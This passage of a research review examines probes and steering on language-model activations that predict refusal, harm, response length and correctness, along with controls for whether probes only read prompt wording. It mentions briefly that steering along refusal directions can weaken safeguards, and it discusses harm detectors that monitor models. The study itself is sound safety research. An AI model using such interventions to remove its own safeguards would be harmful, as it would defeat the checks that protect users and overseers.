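|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the user's last token, requests mostly clustered by whether they were harmful, while at the last template token they clustered by whether the model would refuse them. The researchers also tried two tokens before the end of the user's text and every template token. The user's last token was the only position where both the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused clustered by harm in all three models.

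Refusals tend to start with the same stock phrases, which could explain part of the pattern at the last template token. Harmless and harmful requests that the model will refuse both lead to a first token such as "I", so their late-layer activations should be similar. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2 the pattern began in early layers, where the next word usually can't be read from the activations yet. In Llama 2 it appeared only in later layers, so this explanation is harder to rule out for that model.

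The evidence has other weaknesses. The accepted harmful requests came partly from a different dataset than the refused ones, and the refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of benign questions with alarming words. The appendix suggests that, for the user's last token, the researchers judged acceptance by running the model without template tokens, so the results at the two positions probably come from partly different requests. A plot for Llama 2 is more reassuring because it shows both a harm score and a refusal score for each request. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores, and many accepted harmful requests had positive ones. A steering test also supported the separation between harm and refusal.

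The last token of the user's message carries some information about refusal. Without template tokens, a model has to respond directly from that position. Llama 2 still refused 85% of harmful requests in this setting, Qwen2 81% and Llama 3 59%, compared with 96% to 100% when the template tokens were present.

The last template token is therefore the better place to predict refusals, while the user's last token is better for detecting harmful requests. A harm signal without a matching refusal signal could reveal a harmful request that the model is about to answer, which is why the researchers built a detector on the harm signal. The best positions may differ in other models. *HARC* (2026) compared harm and refusal directions in five model families and found that their separation at the end of the prompt depended on the architecture, but their separation within the response was consistent across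 all five.

A harm probe may also need more varied training data than a refusal probe. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other kinds of risk, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions.

### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. If every refusal shifted activations in that direction, a probe trained on one kind of refusal would work on all of them. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) challenged this finding by identifying families of directions that can each control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts both results. Interventions on such directions can make models refuse harmless requests or weaken their safeguards.

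Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. For each kind, they subtracted the average activation for benign prompts from the average for prompts that the model should decline. In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and benign requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

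Joad and colleagues also analyzed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and others specific to one kind.

The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are weaker evidence of a common core than they seem, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the benign prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the refusals were no closer to each other than to the benign prompts. The steering results and the overlapping features are better evidence of a common core.

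In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own matched controls. They built 213 groups of four prompts that shared a topic and format. Each group had a question the model should decline for lack of knowledge, a request it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. In three models and their refusal-trained variants, the directions for knowledge and safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar.

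Probes trained on safety refusals were right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the common component. Alternatively, the knowledge probes may have relied partly on unfamiliar names, since many of the knowledge questions asked about things that don't exist. That cue would make knowledge refusals easy to detect, and these probes were 95% to 96% accurate on them, but it wouldn't help with safety refusals.

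The two reasons for refusing became distinguishable mainly in the final layers. There, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. A late-layer probe might therefore predict the stated reason as well as the refusal, though it could do so by detecting the words about to appear.

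Itai and colleagues found much less overlap than Son and colleagues did. In Qwen3-4B, the direction for harm had a cosine similarity of 0.19 with the direction for missing knowledge and 0.09 with the direction for ambiguous questions. There is still some overlap, since two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only groups of prompts in which all six models refused both prompts they should refuse and answered both controls. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by type, regardless of how the model responded, and Qwen3-4B often answered ambiguous or unanswerable questions. Their directions for those questions therefore reflect the properties of the question more than the act of refusing. But the filter Son and colleagues used removed every case where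 the model's response didn't match the type of request, so within each kind of refusal their probes can't separate the refusal from its cause.

### The same activation at every temperature

The prompt-end activation doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, because the software applies temperature only afterwards, when it turns the model's scores into probabilities. A probe therefore gives the same prediction at every temperature, even though the chance of refusal can change. Suppose only two first tokens are possible and, at a temperature of 1, the one that opens a refusal has a probability of 0.90. That probability falls to 0.75 at a temperature of 2 and rises to 0.99 at 0.5.

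Clear refusals are quite stable at ordinary temperatures. Howard and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on three collections of prompts. When the model refused a prompt under greedy decoding, it still refused 98.5% to 99.7% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, this rate fell to about 92%, close to the average for all seven models.

Larsen used only harmful prompts and found more variation. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once in five runs at the same temperature.

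| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

These figures are compatible with those of Howard and colleagues. A single unusual response among five counts as a change. Larsen used three labels, so a move from full refusal to a partial answer also counts. The changes at temperature 0 come from rounding and inconsistent labelling.

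A classifier using only simple text features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, predicted which prompts would be unstable with an AUC of 0.73. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable category, while requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. A refusal probe tested mainly on obviously harmful requests will therefore look more reliable than one tested on copyright requests. A probe that outputs a probability also needs recalibrating if the operator changes the temperature, even if it still ranks prompts well.

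### Asking models to predict their own refusals

Probes need access to a model's activations, but anyone can ask a model whether it would refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested such self-reports on four large models that newer ones have since replaced: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three phrasings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation.

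The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model actually refused the request across its phrasings.

| Actual refusal rate | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

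Accuracy on all requests depends partly on the share that the model refuses. Judging by the refusal rates that Gondil gives for the middle levels of harm, about a quarter of requests led to refusals, so always predicting compliance would have been right about three quarters of the time. Outcomes are harder to predict in the middle rows, where the model typically refused one or two of the three phrasings. Always predicting the more common outcome there would be right 67% of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than that, but GPT-5.2 and Llama only about matched it, so those two showed little ability to tell which phrasing they would refuse.

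Gondil uses a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate a model's ability to distinguish the two outcomes from its tendency to predict one of them. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal answers for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 2.56, and a model that guesses has a d′ of 0. A model that predicts refusal more readily, with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, has almost the same d′, 2.58, because it catches more refusals but raises more false alarms. If a quarter of requests lead to refusals, the first model is right 90% of the time and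 the second only 77%.

The four models had d′ values from 2.40 (GPT-5.2) to 3.51 (Sonnet 4). Llama's was 3.29, slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, but Llama predicted refusal far too often and had the lowest accuracy. If the underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUCs of about 0.96 to 0.99, which is close to the probes' scores, although the requests and models were different. For requests near the boundary, d′ dropped to between 0.5 and 2.1.

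Gondil concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design made this result almost inevitable, since with three phrasings the refusal rate can normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Larsen's study is a better test because it used 20 responses per prompt. For about 8% of prompts, the most common of the three labels covered only 40% to 60% of responses, so such requests are uncommon but do exist.

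The models' errors suggest that they may have judged how harmful a request sounded and assumed they would refuse harmful ones. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but then answered. It was wrong on 21% of requests that Gondil had rated likely to be harmful, compared with 9% of borderline ones. Another capable model could use the same method from the text of the request alone, and Gondil did not test whether models predict their own refusals better than other models can.

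## Do the probes read the model's own state or only the wording of the prompt?

Hard questions tend to get long answers, and requests that mention weapons or poisons tend to get refusals. A probe could therefore predict length or refusal from an activation that reflects only how hard a question looks or which words the prompt contains. A high AUC doesn't rule this out, because the words of a prompt can predict the response very well.

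Everything in the prompt-end activation comes from the prompt, so the objection that probes read only the wording needs some care. Researchers can test whether the model has computed something that a simpler method would miss when applied to the same text. If counting words predicts the response as well as the probe does, the probe provides no evidence that the model has computed anything about its response. If the probe does much better, the model has computed something useful, but this may be a better representation of the question rather than anything about the response.

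### Five controls

The simplest control is a constant guess, which for yes-or-no attributes is the more common outcome. If the model refuses 90% of the prompts, a refusal probe that is right 90% of the time is no more accurate than this guess.

A stricter control is a predictor that sees only the text. It may use nothing but the number of words in the prompt, or it may use which words occur. The usual way to do that is called TF-IDF, and in its basic form it gives each word in a prompt this weight:

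weight = (times the word occurs in the prompt) × ln(number of prompts / number of prompts that contain it)

In a collection of 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs once in a prompt gets a weight of 4.6 if only 10 prompts contain it and 0.1 if 900 do. A linear predictor then learns from labelled examples how much each word raises or lowers the expected length or the chance of refusal. The method mostly ignores word order and treats synonyms as unrelated, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

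Researchers can also shuffle the labels, so that each activation gets the label of some other response, and train an identical probe on them. If this probe still beats the constant guess on new prompts, the experiment has a flaw, such as a leak between training and test data. But shuffling also breaks the link between labels and wording, so this control can't rule out that the original probe depends entirely on wording.

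A test on a new dataset is harder to pass, but a probe can still pass it by relying on wording cues that both datasets share. For example, words about weapons probably predict refusals in nearly every dataset.

The last control compares prompts within one category. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 500 questions about events before its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends) and 500 about later events. It answers all the earlier ones and refuses 300 of the later ones. Always predicting an answer is right 70% of the time, while predicting a refusal whenever the question mentions a recent year is right 80% of the time. Among the later questions alone, the year-based rule always predicts a refusal and is right only 60% of the time. A probe that beats 60% on those questions must be using something other than the year.

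### Refusing or making something up

Vladimir Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) used most of these controls to test whether the prompt-end activation predicts how a model will respond to a question it can't answer. The model can refuse or confabulate, meaning that it confidently gives a wrong answer.

Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 concern later events. The obscure facts are included because without them, the model would answer almost all the older questions correctly and almost all the newer ones incorrectly, so a correctness probe could succeed by detecting dates. One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer,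 Rod Steiger, was very likely in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else.

Three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, answered the questions with greedy decoding. Qwen3-1.7B also graded every answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. Kazei trained linear probes at each layer and compared the best probe with the strongest of four baselines. One baseline was TF-IDF, and another used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. A third added the question's subject to those features, and a fourth also added the category the annotator had assigned (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff). The category works as a difficulty rating and isn't strictly part of the text, so the fourth baseline is harder to beat than one that uses only the text.

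The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the probe's margin over the strongest baseline in percentage points, calculated from unrounded values.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Constant guess | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Gemma 2 2B | 53.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | +16.3 |
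| Refusal or wrong answer | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.8 | +2.2 |
| Correct or not | Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not | Gemma 2 2B | 68.1 | 88.0 | 89.7 | +1.7 |
| Correct or not | Llama 3.2 3B | 69.4 | 91.8 | 94.3 | +2.4 |

Llama's correctness probe beats a constant guess by 25 points, but nearly all of this gain disappears when the baseline includes the question's wording, subject and category.

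For refusals, the probes on Qwen and Gemma clearly beat the text baselines. Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points when Kazei used only post-cutoff questions. This check matters because all 147 of Qwen's refusals came on such questions, so its probe could have gained a lot on the full set by detecting dates. Llama's margin of 2.2 points amounts to about 12 questions and is within the variation between test splits. Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, which left its probe little to add to the text baseline. On balanced samples from two other collections of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's refusal probe beat the strongest text baseline by 18 and 25 points.

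For correctness, Qwen's margin was 3.0 points on questions from before the cutoff and −2.5 on the obscure ones alone, where simple text features did better than the probe. None of Qwen's correctness margins exceeded the variation between splits. Even without that variation, margins of about a point would not be meaningful, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four methods. With shuffled labels, this advantage alone produced an average margin of 0.6 points.

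These margins also depend on the grader. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded Qwen's answers using web searches, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei doesn't report how the correctness probe compares with the stricter baselines under the new grades, so the contrast between refusal and correctness on Qwen is less certain than it appears in the table.

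Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the refusal probe's weights into scores for possible next tokens, the ten highest were all forms of "as". Beating the text baselines shows that the model has computed something about its response that a word count misses, but in Qwen's case this may be little more than the first word of the response.

### Why a decision should be easier to read than correctness

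Kazei argues that because the model itself determines whether it refuses, whatever makes a response open with a refusal must be present in the late-layer activations at the end of the prompt.

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the answer, and the model doesn't have to represent it. An early version of ConfabQA asked for the half-life of the muon, a subatomic particle, but its answer key gave the mean lifetime, 2.197 microseconds, instead of the half-life, which is about 1.52 microseconds. Correcting the key would have changed some answers from being marked right to being marked wrong, without changing the model's activations.

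A model can still represent things that correlate with being correct, such as how familiar a name is. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's correctness probe beat the strongest text baseline by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei dropped the refusals, so the probe was not just detecting them. Size probably doesn't explain the difference between the families either, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 6 points on PopQA.

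Kazei suggests that Llama's training explains the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have required an internal signal of whether its answer would be correct. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the model families differ in many other ways. All the models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and correctness may be much easier or harder to read in frontier models.

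### Text baselines for length and success

Merzouk and colleagues tested how well the wording of GSM8K problems predicts the length of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions. The table shows the average error in tokens.

| Predictor | MAE |
|---|---|
| Constant guess (median) | 58.7 |
| Length of the problem | 52.4 |
| TF-IDF | 52.0 |
| Both | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 42.3 |

The text features reduced the error by 8.2 tokens and the probe reduced it by 16.4, so wording accounts for up to half of the probe's gain. Combining problem length with TF-IDF helped little, which suggests that both mostly measure how much work the problem requires. The text features achieved about a third of the improvement possible given the randomness of generation.

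Half probably underestimates what the text contains. A TF-IDF predictor has to learn what every word means from a few thousand labelled examples, so, as with BERT, a better text model might close much of the remaining gap without access to Llama's activations.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares probes with text baselines for predicting whether a model will solve a problem. On maths, its linear probes beat TF-IDF in all nine combinations of model and setting. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under greedy decoding, with an AUC of 0.84 for the probe and 0.64 for TF-IDF. The gap was much smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.68 at its lowest reasoning level and 0.64 and 0.58 at its highest. In one of the nine combinations, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B under greedy decoding, the number of words in the problem was a better predictor (0.73) than the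 linear probe (0.68).

The researchers also ran a more demanding comparison on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores based on student performance. Linear probes predicted these scores well, with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for TF-IDF, which is based on word counts. The models' own success rates were harder to predict, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 for the probes and 0.25 to 0.47 for TF-IDF.

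The probe for success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did at all three reasoning levels, which suggests that it detects more than how hard a problem is for people. The researchers conclude that the model encodes a notion of difficulty specific to itself. However, everything specific to the model could instead come from the probe's training labels, which record this model's successes and failures. If the activations encoded only the type of problem, for instance, the probe could still have learned from the labels that the model struggles with certain types of geometry problem.

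### Shuffled labels and transfer for length

For these two controls, Merzouk and colleagues used a different probe, which estimates at every token of the response how many tokens remain. With the correct labels, its error on GSM8K was 34.5 tokens. Shuffling the labels across responses raised the error to 66.5, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the same number. Shuffling them only within each response raised it to 67.6. The probe in this second control had learned each response's average remaining length but not how far the response had progressed, so most of the accuracy of the probe with correct labels must come from tracking progress. These controls don't show whether the estimate made at the end of the prompt depends on the prompt's wording.

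In the transfer tests, the researchers trained a probe on one dataset, ran it on another, and counted a success if it did better than always guessing the second dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language questions succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, including 10 of the 18 where the new dataset was an artificial counting task. Probes trained on counting tasks succeeded in 2 of 28 cases, and in both the new dataset was the other counting task.

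Llama's probe for counting down is an extreme case. It was off by about 4 tokens on new responses to countdown prompts. When the model counted up, the probe was off by 184 tokens, while the constant guess was off by 118. The length of a countdown depends on a single number in the prompt, so a probe can succeed with any direction in the activations that tracks this number. Natural-language datasets contain no such shortcut, and Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on them has to find a direction that works for many kinds of prompt.

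The 29 successes suggest that these probes did not only memorise one dataset, but the probes could still be relying on the prompt's wording. Problems with more parts may get longer answers in every dataset, and the researchers did not test whether a text predictor would transfer equally well. The 15 failures are also hard to interpret. If responses in the new dataset are shorter on average, a probe may rank them correctly but still fail this test because it overestimates every length.

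### When the prompt explains everything

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report an even larger drop in accuracy. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%.

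Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so a probe that recognised only the dataset would score 100%. The 100% result is therefore no evidence that the model has a separate mode for each type. The fall to chance doesn't show that the model lacks such modes, either. Removing what the source dataset predicts is nearly the same as subtracting each dataset's average activation, which leaves all three groups with almost the same average and gives a linear probe almost nothing to separate them by. This would have happened even if the difference between the groups had come entirely from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they recommend comparing types of reasoning within a single dataset or building datasets that share one format.

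A refusal probe has the same weakness if its harmful requests come from one dataset and its harmless ones from another, because it may have learned to distinguish the datasets.

Related work on introspection shows that text can predict even labels that researchers compute from a model's own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted short descriptions of people's actions into two groups according to Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they interpreted as evidence that it could monitor its internal state.

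Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the experiment with a text control. They trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These classifiers predicted one version of the labels at least as well as the model did. Ji-An and colleagues had created another version using a probe trained to detect unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training that probe, the labels it produced no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of a constant guess.

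These experiments tested models' reports about themselves. A probe can extract information that the model can't describe, so the results don't directly undermine the probes for length or refusal. The experiments do show that a label can come from a model's activations and still be predictable without access to them. Whether models can introspect is also unsettled. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, on a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer.

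Researchers could also test whether probes read the model's own state by training two probes on the same labels, one using the model's own activations and the other using those of a different model of similar ability. If both predicted the responses equally well, the probes would be detecting properties of the prompt that any capable reader can identify. If the model's own activations gave better predictions, they would contain information specific to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for self-reports and found that, after fine-tuning for the task, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. In the *Length Value Model* experiments, a separate model predicted length better than an activation-based method, but the comparison was unequal because the separate model had much more training for the task.

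### Is it planning?

Dong and colleagues say that a model does "response planning" if a probe on the prompt's activations can make "non-trivial" predictions about an attribute of the whole response. Merzouk and colleagues found a similar signal for length but decline to call it planning, because their results don't show that the model uses the estimate.

Dong and colleagues' definition has the advantage that anyone can test it. Besides probe accuracy and transfer between datasets, they cite the way information about the response builds up over the layers, which they take as a sign of learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. This buildup makes it unlikely that the probes detect only individual words. But a model also needs several layers to work out what a question means and how difficult it is, so a signal that reflects only the question could build up in the same way.

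The definition is also too broad. A probe that detects the word "haiku" can predict that a request for a haiku will get a short response, even if the model doesn't represent length. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that activations encode more information than models use. If so, finding information in an activation doesn't show that the information guides the response.

The countdown task shows why Merzouk and colleagues are right to be cautious. When the prompt asks a model to count down from 200, the activations must encode the number 200, because the model is about to write it. A probe can accurately predict the response's length from this number, and by Dong and colleagues' definition the model has planned its response. But a model could do the task perfectly by subtracting one each time and stopping at zero, without estimating how many tokens it will write.

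## Does the model use the signals that the probes read?

As the countdown task shows, a probe can predict length accurately even if the model never estimates it. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the response changes.

The usual method is steering, which adds a vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αw

Here *h* is the original activation, *w* is the vector, and α sets the size and sign of the push. If h = (6, 2), w = (1, 0) and α = 4, the new activation is (10, 2), and the model continues its computation from there.

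A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the signal it reads influences the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei trained two probes to distinguish refusals from wrong answers on Qwen3-1.7B, one using activations from just before the model's final rescaling step and the other using activations from just after it. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 88.9% and 89.4%. But when Kazei steered the model with each probe's direction at the same strength, the direction from before rescaling produced refusal openings for 41% of the wrong answers, and the one from after rescaling did so for 92%. A probe for correctness gave no usable steering direction, since steering either way along it at the strongest setting turned 17% of wrong answers into correct ones.

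### Control is not consultation

Successful steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when left undisturbed. Kazei also searched directly for the vector that most increased the probability of a refusal opening. Adding this vector, scaled to about a fifth of the activation's length, produced refusal openings for 97% of wrong answers, compared with 29% for the probe's direction. Because Kazei chose the vector for this effect, its success is not evidence that the model normally uses it.

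Adding a large vector in almost any direction can also change a model's behaviour simply by disrupting it. On yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would change about half its answers. A good test therefore compares the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length, or with orthogonal (perpendicular) ones, and checks that the steered text still makes sense. Even with these controls, the effects of very large vectors are hard to interpret. At 1.2 times the activation's length, one of Kazei's three random vectors turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers.

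Five studies have steered the attributes that probes predict:

| Attribute | Study | Source of the vector | Where the researchers added it | Random or orthogonal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Merzouk and colleagues | Probe for the tokens remaining | One layer, every position | No |
| Reasoning length | *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* | Hard minus easy problems | Every layer, every position | No |
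| Final answer | Cox and colleagues | "Yes" minus "no" answers | One layer, every position after the prompt | Yes |
| Harm and refusal | *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | Harmful minus harmless requests; refused minus accepted ones | One layer, many prompt tokens | No, but compares two directions |
| Factual refusal | Kazei | Probe for refusals versus wrong answers | One layer, last prompt token | Yes |

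Only Kazei changed the last prompt token alone. The other experiments don't isolate the signal that a prompt-end probe reads.

### Response length

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K test problems, one layer at a time. They took the steering vector from the probe that estimates how many tokens remain throughout a response, not the one that predicts total length at the end of the prompt. The table shows the mean response length in tokens.

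| Layer | α = −8 | α = −4 | α = 0 | α = +4 | α = +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

At layer 24, response length rose steadily with α. At layer 8, a small positive push made responses shorter, and at layer 16, with the same push, 67% of responses reached the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the results, so the steady rise may depend on that choice.

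The researchers checked the quality of the text by calculating how probable the steered responses were under the unsteered model. At layer 24, the typical probability per token fell from about 84% to 73% at worst, which suggests that the text remained fairly normal. This check can miss failures. With α = +12 at layer 8, every response ran to the limit, yet the typical probability was still 79%, probably because repetitive text is easy to predict. The researchers did not check whether the steered solutions were correct, so a 155-token solution may leave out necessary steps.

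They also did not test random vectors. Disruption alone would be unlikely to shorten responses when α is negative and lengthen them when α is positive, so the direction probably influences length at layer 24. But a vector that made the stop marker slightly more or less likely at every token would have the same effect, even if the model never estimated the response's length in advance.

### Reasoning length

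*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* steered with the average difference between activations on harder maths problems and on the easiest ones. The strength α ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, so the change at each layer was at most a fifth of that difference. But the researchers steered at every layer, so the total change could have been much larger.

On maths problems, negative steering shortened the chain of thought and positive steering generally lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The vector therefore doesn't just lengthen all text. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Without steering, it wrote 2,253 tokens and checked its result in several ways. With steering, it grouped the numbers into 50 pairs, each equal to −1, and stopped.

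Moderate positive steering raised average accuracy on three sets of maths problems by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain on a single set was 5.8 points, on the 2024 AIME competition, which is 14 more correct responses out of 240 (eight for each of 30 problems). If the researchers chose the steering strength that did best on these same problems, part of the gain comes from that choice.

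The effects were less regular on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. Each cell shows the mean number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy.

| Model | α = −0.2 | α = 0 | α = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 1,022 / 5.7% | 6,998 / 33.9% | 8,380 / 40.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 886 / 15.4% | 6,366 / 50.8% | 5,137 / 50.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 266 / 17.4% | 5,881 / 55.8% | 7,274 / 54.3% |
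| QwQ-32B | 6,490 / 48.4% | 8,088 / 60.6% | 9,863 / 55.9% |

For the 14B model, a positive push shortened the reasoning. For the three distilled models, the strongest negative push reduced accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Many of their responses probably contained no usable answer, so steering at this strength did more than shorten the reasoning.

The researchers also examined the logit of the marker that ends the chain of thought. Negative steering raised it and positive steering lowered it, and both changed it much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens. When the researchers doubled this logit directly, the 7B model's reasoning on MATH problems fell from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but the text after the reasoning grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying the logit by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero for all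 five models. The researchers conclude that the logit changes under steering are a result of planning, not its cause.

Multiplication is a crude test, though, because it would lower a logit of 20 to 16, making the token about 55 times less likely relative to any other token. Adding a small constant would be closer to what steering does. The researchers also report that positive steering favours words such as "Wait", which often introduce a second look at a problem, and they take this as further evidence that the control is not superficial. But the reported increase in the logit of "Wait" was less than one ten-millionth, which is far too small to matter.

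These experiments show that the hard-minus-easy direction affects reasoning length. But it's unclear from them whether the direction encodes an instruction to reason for longer or the problem's difficulty, because the researchers built it by contrasting hard and easy problems.

### Final answers

Cox and colleagues took the direction that separated "yes" from "no" answers in the activations at the end of the prompt, and steered the model with it while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. On questions that the model had originally answered correctly, they steered towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they also steered with random orthogonal vectors of the same length.

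Steering along the chosen direction changed more answers than steering along orthogonal vectors, most clearly in the two largest chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Orthogonal vectors changed fewer answers in those models than in the smaller ones. In general, strong steering along orthogonal vectors changed about half the answers, as guessing would, and strong steering of either kind often left no readable answer. The chosen direction's larger effect makes it unlikely that it works only by disrupting the model.

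When steering produced a wrong answer, GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In a random sample of 200 such responses, 47 had false premises and a conclusion that followed from them. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, as when a model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then called that statement implausible. The largest group, 108 responses, had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

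The researchers argue that inventing a suitable false premise takes intact reasoning ability. This is plausible for those 47 responses, but the 108 with both faults look more like the result of damage. In the 40 with true premises, steering changed the answer without first changing the argument, and may simply have favoured one answer token at the end. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer begins.

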